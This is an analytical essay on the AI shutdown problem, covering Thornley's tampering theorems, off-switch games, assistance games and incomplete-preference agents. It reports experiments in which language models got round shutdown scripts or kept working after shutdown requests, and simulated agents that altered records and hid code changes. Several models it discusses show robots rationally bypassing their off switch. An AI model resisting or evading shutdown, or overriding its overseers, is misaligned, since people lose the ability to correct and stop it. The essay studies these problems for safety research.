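The Second Theorem shows how rarely that can happen if the agent's preferences are complete. Complete preferences have no preferential gaps, so whenever the agent lacks a preference between two options, it is indifferent between them. Thornley's online essay on incomplete preferences illustrates the difference with two choices. Someone choosing between two identical envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, is indifferent, and adding a bill to either envelope would make them prefer it. Someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown has a preferential gap, since they would probably still be torn if one of the salaries rose a little.

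Suppose an agent satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and has no preference between a short trajectory in which it finds 4 facts and a long one in which it finds 3. It is then indifferent between them, by Completeness. If the agent is good at finding facts, it prefers a long trajectory with 4 facts to a long one with 3. It therefore prefers the long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one, by Transitivity. The same reasoning applies to any improvement or worsening of either trajectory, so the agent can lack a preference between a given short trajectory and at most one long trajectory.

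Thornley considers an agent that can find 0 to 5 facts in a short trajectory and 0 to 5 in a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. If it cares only about the number of facts, it is indifferent in the 6 pairs with equal numbers, prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and prefers the short one in the other 15. An agent that always preferred to run longer would have a preference in all 36.

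The problem gets worse when the agent makes finer distinctions. If it can find up to 100 facts and prefers each extra one, there are 10,201 pairs, and it can be neutral in at most 101 of them, or just under 1%. The first of the two trade-offs Thornley draws from the theorems is that the more discriminating an agent is, the more often it will care about the button. When Soares and colleagues tried a fixed payoff for shutdown, the range of safe payoffs similarly shrank towards a single value. The Second Theorem shows that an agent with complete and transitive preferences has this difficulty even if it does not add up utilities.

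However, an agent might face only a few of the 36 possible pairs in practice, and the count doesn't show which. An agent could also be useful without such tidy preferences, for example if it preferred more facts to fewer only most of the time. Thornley therefore writes that the theorem "suggests" frequent tampering. The strict logical result is narrower but harder to avoid, because an agent that prefers one long trajectory to another can be neutral between any given short trajectory and at most one of them.

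### What a patient agent will pay

In practice, tampering uses up resources, and the paperclip machine would not have disabled its switch if doing so had used up enough of them. The Third Theorem addresses the hope that this loss of resources will deter useful agents from tampering with the button, and the result depends on how patient the agent is.

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it achieves things, so it is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩. The theorem requires only minimal patience, which means that in at least one case the agent accepts less now for more later. An agent without even this would always take the most it could get at the next step. Since every action begins a new step, it would look to people as if it were "flailing wildly", in Thornley's words.

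The exact condition compares three trajectories, with ≻ meaning "preferred to":

$$\langle \mathbf{a},\,i-e,\,\mathbf{b},\,j+ke,\,\mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a},\,i,\,\mathbf{b},\,j,\,\mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a},\,i+e,\,\mathbf{b},\,j-le,\,\mathbf{c}\rangle$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the agent's utilities at an earlier and a later step, and the bold letters stand for whatever happens at the other steps. The agent is willing to give up $e$ early on to gain $ke$ later, and it refuses an extra $e$ early on if it would lose $le$ later. For example, an agent due to find 10 facts today and 10 tomorrow might prefer ⟨5, 25⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨15, 2⟩, so $e$ is 5, $k$ is 3 and $l$ is 1.6.

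The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity. It adds a condition called Pareto Indifference, by which the agent is indifferent between trajectories that match in their utilities at every step and in when someone presses the button. Now compare ⟨10, 10⟩ with ⟨10, shutdown⟩, in which people switch the agent off before it can do anything tomorrow. Completeness leaves three possibilities:

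- If the agent prefers ⟨10, 10⟩, then it also prefers ⟨5, 25⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It will give up 5 facts today for a future without the shutdown.
- If it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩, then it prefers that to ⟨15, 2⟩ as well. It will give up 5 facts today to be shut down.
- If it is indifferent, both of these preferences follow.

So whatever the agent thinks of shutdown, in at least one case it would sacrifice something to influence whether the button is pressed. A useful agent has to be patient in many cases, and each one adds another preference for making such a sacrifice.

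In Thornley's own example, the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which takes little patience. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. The agent also places no value on an extra step in which it finds nothing, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. So it would give up all 50 of today's facts, along with the resources it needed to find them, to stay on for another day.

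Thornley's second trade-off is that the same patience which makes an agent good at long jobs also makes it willing to give up more to influence a later press of the shutdown button. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values 101 facts tomorrow at 50.5 facts today, so it would give up about 50 at most. With a factor of 0.9, it values them at 90.9 and would give up 90.

The theorem concerns how much the agent would be willing to give up to disable the button, not how much disabling it would actually take. In the first of the three cases above, giving up 5 facts gets the agent a future with 25 facts in it, which is better than the 10 it stood to lose. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a trade will be available. If disabling the button used up 95 facts' worth of resources, even the agent with a factor of 0.9 would leave it alone. But the theorem does rule out assuming that any loss,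 however small, will deter the agent. Designers who rely on such losses have to know how large they are, and keep them large as the agent becomes more capable.

### Which condition to give up

Some of the conditions are necessary for an agent to be useful. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. One that violated Better Chances might prefer success to failure without preferring a 90% chance of success to a 50% chance, and it is hard to see how it could act sensibly under uncertainty.

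Transitivity and the condition about indifference-shifted lotteries are different, since an agent might occasionally violate either and still do good work. Thornley doubts that such violations would help. The proof of the First Theorem uses these conditions mainly to extend a preference from one version of an outcome to another that differs only in the record of tampering. An agent that didn't extend its preferences this way might still prefer Prevent to Leave when it compared the two directly.

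An agent with Armstrong's correcting term breaks Option Set Independence, because the value it puts on shutting down rises and falls with what it could have achieved otherwise. Thornley thinks this approach "shows some promise" but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found. An agent might also make fewer distinctions or care less about the future, but either change would make it less useful.

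The remaining assumption is Completeness. Both the Second and the Third Theorem need it, and Thornley's later work proposes giving it up. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which an agent can block or cause its own shutdown. The agent's payoff in that model is the satisfaction of human preferences, so the case for incompleteness extends beyond agents that count facts or paperclips.

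The most obvious condition to drop is that the agent doesn't mind having tampered, since people could train it to mind. An agent with a strong enough aversion to tampering would choose Leave even if it preferred to stay on, so the First Theorem would not apply to it. It would probably also technically escape the Third Theorem, because it would distinguish between two trajectories with the same utilities and shutdown time if it had tampered in only one of them. That violates Pareto Indifference, unless the utilities already count the tampering. The objection to this approach is therefore about training, and the theorems only help support it.

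### Training an agent not to tamper

Suppose trainers put an agent in a setting where it can block someone's path to the shutdown button, and they give it a lower reward when it does. After enough rounds, it always lets the person through. It may have learned only not to stand in the way, though the trainers might conclude that it has become averse to tampering.

An agent could keep people from pressing a button in many other ways, such as hiding behaviour that its users wouldn't like, making promises or threats, getting other agents to do the blocking, or setting up a decoy button. Trainers could penalise each of these, but they still couldn't tell whether the agent had a general aversion to manipulation or a collection of specific aversions, because nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough. Thornley suspects that a collection is a real possibility, since no simple formula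 separates manipulation from everything else an agent might do. An agent with gaps in its aversion would also have a reason to look for them, and by the Third Theorem a patient agent may give up a good deal in the search.

The aversion might also be too weak. In training, the agent never has much to gain by tampering, so a moderate aversion is enough to prevent it. After release, the agent might find a chance to gain far more by tampering, and that could outweigh the aversion. Holtman's simulated agent behaved this way, letting its reward function change when the offer of petrol cars was large enough. Thornley still thinks such training is worth trying, but as one part of a solution, because it can't give developers real assurance by itself.

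Recent experiments partly support the worry about narrowness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misaligned behaviour. The model's score improved on that test but not on separate measures that the training had not targeted. This is what we would expect if the model had acquired a specific aversion. However, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, did carry over to unfamiliar situations, even though this material looked nothing like the test.

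A general disposition therefore seems trainable to some degree, which is more than Thornley's argument would suggest. How far it extends is less clear. After Anthropic had made substantial progress on tests in which models resorted to blackmail, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. These findings aren't direct evidence about off switches, but they show that a good result on one kind of misconduct reveals little about the next, and there are many ways an agent could interfere with a shutdown button.

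### Does a request to shut down change the agent's preferences?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad argues that the First Theorem leaves out the most important moment, when a person asks the agent to stop. The example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but drops it when told to, because its preference given the command is different from its preference without one. Thornley's agent weighs staying on against shutting down without anyone having asked it for anything.

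Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may or may not ask the agent to shut down. The request can change the agent's beliefs. People seldom make such an urgent request without a reason, so the agent should now think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. The request also changes the history. An agent that respects what people want may not care whether it touches a button that nobody has mentioned, but still care about defying a direct request.

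Neither change refutes the theorem. To illustrate a change of belief, suppose the agent values staying on at 10 facts, shutting down at zero and a catastrophe at −1,000 facts. Before the request, it puts the chance of a catastrophe if it stays on at 0.1%, so staying on is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and it chooses Prevent. After the request, it puts the chance at 5%, so staying on is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and it chooses Cause. Both times, it meets all six conditions and does what the First Theorem predicts. Thorstad accepts this, and doesn't count it as a failure if an agent helps to bring about its own shutdown when it would otherwise do great harm.

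The change of history works differently, because an agent that minds defying a request violates the condition about attempted manipulation, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Thornley had already named that condition as a natural one to challenge. Thorstad is therefore objecting to the further claim that powerful agents will in fact have the preferences that lead to tampering, and this objection is right. The theorems connect preferences with behaviour, and the Second Theorem shows that preferences about the button will be common, but none of the three can show that an agent will still prefer to stay on after someone has warned it of a disaster.

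How reassuring this is depends on what the agent cares about. An agent that counts only facts learns from a request that a press is now more likely. Suppose the request raises its estimate of the chance of a press under Leave from 0.5 to 0.9, while Prevent would still lower that chance to 0.1. With 10 facts at stake, the expected gain from prevention rises from 4 facts to 8, so the agent would give up twice as many facts to tamper. The off-switch game, a model of an agent that is unsure what people want, gives precise conditions under which a request should count as useful information instead.

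Thorstad replies that only a very indifferent agent would behave like this. Thornley argues that agents may not always do what people want, but that is a much weaker claim than that they would ignore an emphatic warning and go on to cause a catastrophe. Developers need to train a special aversion to tampering only if agents are already disposed to do that, and Thorstad thinks that those who expect such agents should have to argue for it. This seems fair as a criticism of arguments for existential risk, but a developer who is about to release a powerful system needs grounds for confidence that the system will stop. Training also has to produce respect for requests, which could turn out too narrow or too weak in the same ways as an aversion to tampering.

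The objection also covers too few cases for a task-limited AI. Thorstad considers only those in which continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. People would want to stop a task-limited machine for many more ordinary reasons, such as a change of plan or a shortage of computing power, and such a request is no evidence of disaster. The agent would have to comply out of respect for the request, rather than to avoid a catastrophe. An agent that expects an unwelcome request can also try to prevent anyone from sending it, and at that point it has no request to respect.

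Experiments on language models provide some evidence that requests change behaviour. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

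Newer models mostly stop when someone asks them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents and developers working on software and tested how seven current models responded. The models could check a signature to see whether a request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in real developers' sessions. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second set of tasks, but its rate on the first set was 0.9%, so compliance in one setting was a poor predictor of compliance in another.

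These were ordinary interruptions, but the models explained their responses differently. Some doubted that the request was genuine. Others put the task first, sometimes after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 received a request saying that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop at once, and took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This is a change of belief in response to a request, as Thorstad describes, but it led the model to continue working.

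When Biyani and colleagues ran the coding tasks without the signature check, most of the models complied less often. On the second set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 never refused to shut down with the check, but carried on working in 23% of trials without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom refused a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones planted in the files it was reading. In all of these trials the request had already arrived, so they measured only whether a model shuts down when told to. A model that persuaded its operator not to send the request would have been scored as fully compliant.

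## Deference that comes from uncertainty about human preferences

An agent that tries to give people what they want, but is unsure what that is, can learn about their preferences from a request to shut down. It may therefore serve its goal best by not disabling its off switch.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. It uses a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a machine share one utility function but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does. More recent papers call such models assistance games. Designers make satisfying human preferences the machine's goal and leave it to find out what those preferences are, instead of adding a correcting term to a goal they don't trust.

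### A robot that can act, wait or switch itself off

In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's payoff is the action's value to the human, or zero if the robot ends up off. The human knows this value, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

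Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore waits, and it would give up as much as 4 to keep the switch working.

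Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident. For example, if a good action is worth 10 and a bad one −10, a robot that is 99% sure the action is good would expect 9.8 from acting and 9.9 from waiting. The same reasoning is behind a standard theorem about the value of information, that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, because it would lose the benefit of actions the human would have approved.

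This reason for deference depends on the press being connected to the value of the action. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, regardless of what it was about to do, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. Likewise, in the model behind utility indifference, a press is not evidence about the agent's goal.

This robot is an ordinary expected utility maximiser with complete preferences, but it escapes Thornley's First Theorem because tampering here changes the value of staying on as well as its probability. Staying on is worth 10 if the human has approved the action and only 2 if the robot has disabled the switch. Thorstad draws on the same model to argue that a request should change an agent's beliefs.

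Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $q$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-q)(10)+0.4q(-10)=6-10q,$$

which falls below the 2 from acting once $q$ exceeds 0.4. If the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, with the same stakes of 10 either way, waiting is worth $10(p-q)$ and acting is worth $10(2p-1)$. So a robot that leans towards acting will wait only while $q<1-p$, which means that the human must be less likely to make a mistake than the robot is to be wrong about the action.

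That condition is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But the condition also lets the robot judge whether its overseer is competent enough to stop it.

### When the robot becomes sure

A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 has $p=1$, so it tolerates no human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Even then, the robot gains nothing by waiting.

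They also give a formula for what happens between complete certainty and wide uncertainty. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, and $C$ the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

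$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The second part is what the robot would lose by submitting to corrections unrelated to the action's value. The first part has to outweigh this loss, and grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's value.

Designers can't simply increase a robot's uncertainty to be safe. In a simulation where the robot received a noisy signal of a customer's preferences, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the signal justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

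The robot's uncertainty would also shrink over time, because CIRL is designed for the machine to learn. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such a machine does better by observing people to learn what they want, and then acting on it, than by deferring. In the example above, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would expect 6, because it would act in the good cases and switch off in the bad ones. Waiting for a fallible human is worth $6-10q$, so the robot would rather learn and decide alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

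If the robot stops deferring to people because it has learned their preferences correctly, this may do no harm. But it is then a sovereign AI, for which human correction can only introduce mistakes. A developer who chose a task-limited design to keep a working off switch would have one only while the robot was still learning.

Giving an agent the right goal does not by itself make it preserve people's ability to shut it down. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a capable agent that treats both its goal and its competence as settled. Such an agent gains from making people less likely to overrule it, even if its goal is human welfare, because it can often manage the people who hold the veto without doing much harm to anyone. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is truly unsure of its goal, but only if its uncertainty is accurate and the humans are rational enough.

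### When the uncertainty is about the wrong thing

A robot can be uncertain about human preferences and still have no reason to defer to the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about the human that is equally likely to be true or false. The robot knows these odds, but there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in its reward formula, which would make it score the −50 outcome as +54.

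The faulty robot prefers the risky action in both cases, since 2 and 54 are each more than 1. It is unsure about the human, but nothing it could learn about the human would change its choice, so it ignores the human's orders. In 5% of cases the formula is faulty and the risky action is disastrous, which alone lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human has no strategy with a positive expected value.

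Adding an off switch to this game makes no difference if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can order the safe action and press the switch when the robot does anything else. The value is then 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, so the expected value is 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

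In a more vivid example from Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an AI that is supposed to serve human preferences is unsure only about humans' favourite colour, and it plans to fill the universe with paperclips of that colour.

Carey objects that people need an off switch mainly for cases where other safeguards have failed. The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't apply to a robot with the wrong reward formula or the wrong prior (its beliefs about human preferences before it has any evidence), and these are among the errors an off switch is supposed to protect against.

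### When people make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction. At each step, a human who knows the true preferences orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what its current estimate of those preferences recommends. The paper proves that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, so with a fallible human the robot does better by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best one.

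An off switch is a weak safeguard if it works only when pressing it is the best choice. Milli and colleagues see the long-run result as desirable if the robot's model is right, since a car should obey an owner who takes over because it is driving too fast in snow, but not a child who turns on manual mode by accident. For now, they recommend designs that err on the side of obedience.

Their model and Hadfield-Menell's both assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption and allows any belief and any pattern of human error. It shows that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case.

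Whether the robot defers depends on which kind of mistake the human makes, as well as on the overall error rate. Let $q_+$ be the chance that the human stops a good action and $q_-$ the chance that the human lets a bad one through. In the running example, waiting is worth $6-6q_+-4q_-$ and acting is worth 2. If the human never stops a good action, the robot prefers to wait unless the human lets every bad action through. But if the human catches every bad action and also stops more than two-thirds of the good ones, the robot does better to act without asking. This is a problem for the task-limited plan, because sensible supervisors of a dangerous machine would stop it whenever they had doubts, and they would often be wrong.

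Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is artificial for Wängberg and colleagues to represent an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result. In their own model, the human chooses at random between options that seem almost equally good, and the robot learns the human's tastes from a list of past choices, such as how much butter to put in a risotto. The main conclusion still holds that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

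Even a human who never makes a mistake may not be able to stop a robot that has more than one chance to act. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds in which action A is worth −1 each time and action B is worth +1. The robot proposes A, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot ignores the order because shutting down is worth 0, while staying on and proposing B in the next round could earn it up to 99. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", fixes this case. A human who wanted to hear another proposal would choose "wait", so an order to shut down implies that no available action is worth taking.

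Freedman and Gleave find two other problems harder to fix. People make more mistakes when they evaluate long, complicated plans, so a robot has more reason to overrule them on the plans that matter most. Asking about one small step at a time would reduce the mistakes, but each question takes up the human's time, and a robot that counts this as a loss will sometimes act without asking. Most people would probably prefer that to a robot that asks for approval before picking up a mug.

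### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human perfectly rational but lets each side see only part of the situation. In the main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

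| Operating system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal arrangement, so the best assistant for a flawless human sometimes bypasses the off switch.

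Garber and colleagues also prove that always waiting is optimal for the assistant if its observations add nothing to what the human knows. They prove that the assistant can do equally well without ever waiting if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows. A highly capable AI, with more sensors and faster processing than its users, would probably be closer to the second case.

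Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send more messages, can also make it wait less. In one construction, allowing one extra message changes the assistant from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the assistant can report everything it has seen, however, always waiting is optimal.

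This behaviour may be harmful even though the assistant bypasses the switch only when doing so gives the human a higher average payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, so the best policy by those payoffs may not be the best for people. Their results cover only one round of play with free feedback, and they leave open how common such cases are in practice. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks separate safety goals above the task, a fix that belongs with the designs that rewrite an agent's goals.

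### Why off-switching is not guaranteed

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a machine that serves human preferences might still not defer. One is that the machine might not value learning about those preferences. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Designers may want an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when evidence is thin, and both kinds sometimes prefer to avoid information. Correct updating also takes so much computation that a real machine could only approximate it, and a machine that knew this about itself would sometimes rationally turn down free information.

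The other reason is that human signals can mislead. Neth adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice's answer is always right, she approves 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5-41\varepsilon$, so booking without asking is better once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

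Rob could mishear Alice, or she could be lying or deceiving herself, so an error rate above 1.2% is plausible. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. To defer, it would have to act on her answer as well as listen to it.

Neth concludes that the proof of deference needs strong assumptions, and that nobody has given good reasons to think failures would be rare without them. This doesn't show that machines of this kind will usually resist being switched off, but even rare failures could be catastrophic if a machine can make irreversible changes.

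### How much value loading this requires

Every positive result about the off-switch game begins with an agent that is already trying to satisfy human preferences. To build one, designers would have to make satisfying people's preferences the machine's goal, give it a range of possible preferences that includes the real ones, and give it a reasonably accurate account of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. That is a substantial part of value loading, though less than a sovereign AI needs, because nobody has to specify the preferences in advance. The task-limited plan was supposed to avoid loading human values, but with this approach the off switch works only if the developers have succeeded in loading some of them.

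A defender could reply that a rough prior over preferences is enough. This is true with a perfectly rational human, since the theorem requires only that the robot assign some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A rough prior also leaves some room for human error. Suppose the action in the running example really has a 0.6 chance of being good, but the robot's prior puts it at 0.8, and the human errs 10% of the time. By the robot's estimate, waiting is worth 7 and acting is worth 6, so it still waits. It would stop deferring only if it put the chance that the action is good above 0.9.

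Simulations by Milli and colleagues also partly support the reply. When they gave the robot irrelevant features to consider, so that it allowed for preferences people didn't have, it was more obedient than a robot with the correct list and still learned to do well. When they left out features that people cared about, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. So a designer risks much less with a prior that is too broad than with one that leaves something out.

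Neth answers that the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. This seems too strong if "right" means exactly right, because the calculations above leave room for error, but the amount of room varies widely. If Rob had thought the hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60, booking would be worth 10 and asking would be worth $18-26\varepsilon$, so Rob would ask as long as Alice's answers were wrong less than about 31% of the time. With the more optimistic prior, the limit was 1.2%. Whether the switch works therefore depends on how confident the prior makes the machine, and a developer with only a rough prior will not know which kind of case applies.

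Learning won't reliably correct a bad prior either. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated robots that inferred people's goals from systematically biased behaviour. A robot that treated the biases as random noise could end up with worse beliefs than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. With a correct model of the biases, it could learn more than it would have from a perfectly rational person. Rough knowledge of what people want may therefore be tolerable only if the machine has a good model of their biases.

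Milli and colleagues suggest a way to check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for a trial period, and if its model often disagrees with the human's first order in an interaction, it concludes that the model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this improved the results when features were missing. Carey points out that the check relies on the same faulty model. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one will count the human's choice of the good action as a correct prediction, pass the test and then perform the bad action indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would never obey an instruction to shut down.

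A bounded task makes the prior easier to write, because a machine that paints cars needs to account for few human preferences, but the designer can still leave something out. Neth repeats Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A designer listing what people want from a climate project could easily forget the colour of the sky, and a machine whose model omits it might be confident enough to go ahead without asking. People most need the off switch for side effects that nobody thought to list, which are also the cases where a machine relying on its prior is most likely to be overconfident.

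Carey therefore proposes adding a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the prior and the reward formula are wrong. The machine must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks a CIRL system could probably meet these conditions. However, the conditions restate much of the original shutdown problem, now for a machine whose uncertainty about human preferences may no longer make it defer.

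## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

Utility indifference and uncertainty about human preferences both leave an agent's preferences complete, but Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) argues that developers should train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs, while keeping ordinary preferences about what it achieves in that time. Even an agent that ended up caring only about paperclips would then let people switch it off, so the task-limited plan would have an off switch without value loading.

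### Separate rankings for short and long runs

The proposed condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent that satisfies it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between any two trajectories of different lengths. Length means the number of steps before shutdown, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ has length 2. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when it can have either, and lacks a preference if it sometimes picks X and sometimes Y.

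The lack of preference has to be a preferential gap rather than indifference. Any improvement to one option breaks indifference, so the Second Theorem would apply again to an indifferent agent. If the agent has a preferential gap between a short trajectory with 4 facts and a long one with 3, it can still lack a preference when the long trajectory improves to 4 facts, or even to 400. A POST agent has no preference in any of the 36 pairs in Thornley's example, while an agent with complete preferences has one in at least 30. The POST agent still prefers more facts to fewer when the trajectories are the same length.

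A gap blocks the Third Theorem in a similar way. Completeness requires an agent to prefer ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, have the opposite preference, or be indifferent. An agent with a gap between the two does none of these. It can be patient, preferring ⟨5, 25⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, but Transitivity then doesn't imply that it prefers ⟨5, 25⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it need not be willing to make sacrifices.

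### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent in the real world never knows exactly how long it will run, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. This matters because a POST agent that saw resisting shutdown as a long trajectory and allowing it as a short one would pick at random, and so would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent won't see the choice that way. Resisting shutdown might give it a 1% chance of being shut down at the first step and a 99% chance at the second, and allowing shutdown might reverse those odds. Both options give some probability to both lengths, so Thornley calls them *same-length lotteries*. A competent agent should face only lotteries of this kind, because it shouldn't rule out any length altogether. If it gave a length zero probability, updating on evidence could never raise that probability, and the agent might bet everything it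 had against that length for no gain.

Thornley next uses three more conditions to show that a POST agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. Negative Dominance requires that an agent that prefers one lottery to another also prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This rules out preferences between lotteries with no lengths in common. Acyclicity forbids circular preferences. Non-Arbitrariness requires that if the agent has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it prefers an option that is likely enough to give a better trajectory and never gives a worse one.

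The last two conditions conflict with POST unless the agent has no preferences of this kind at all. Suppose that three states of the world are equally likely, and that a two-thirds chance of a better trajectory is high enough. The numbers below are dollars earned.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, 3 | short, 3 | short, 3 |
| B | short, 2 | short, 2 | long, 5 |
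| C | short, 1 | long, 4 | long, 4 |
| D | long, 3 | long, 3 | long, 3 |
| E | short, 5 | long, 2 | long, 2 |
| F | short, 4 | short, 4 | long, 1 |

The agent prefers A to B in the first two states and has no preference in the third, where their lengths differ, so it prefers A to B overall. By the same reasoning, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F and F to A, so its preferences form a cycle. If the agent needs a higher chance than two-thirds to prefer one option to another, a table with more states also produces a cycle.

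### Declining to pay for a longer run

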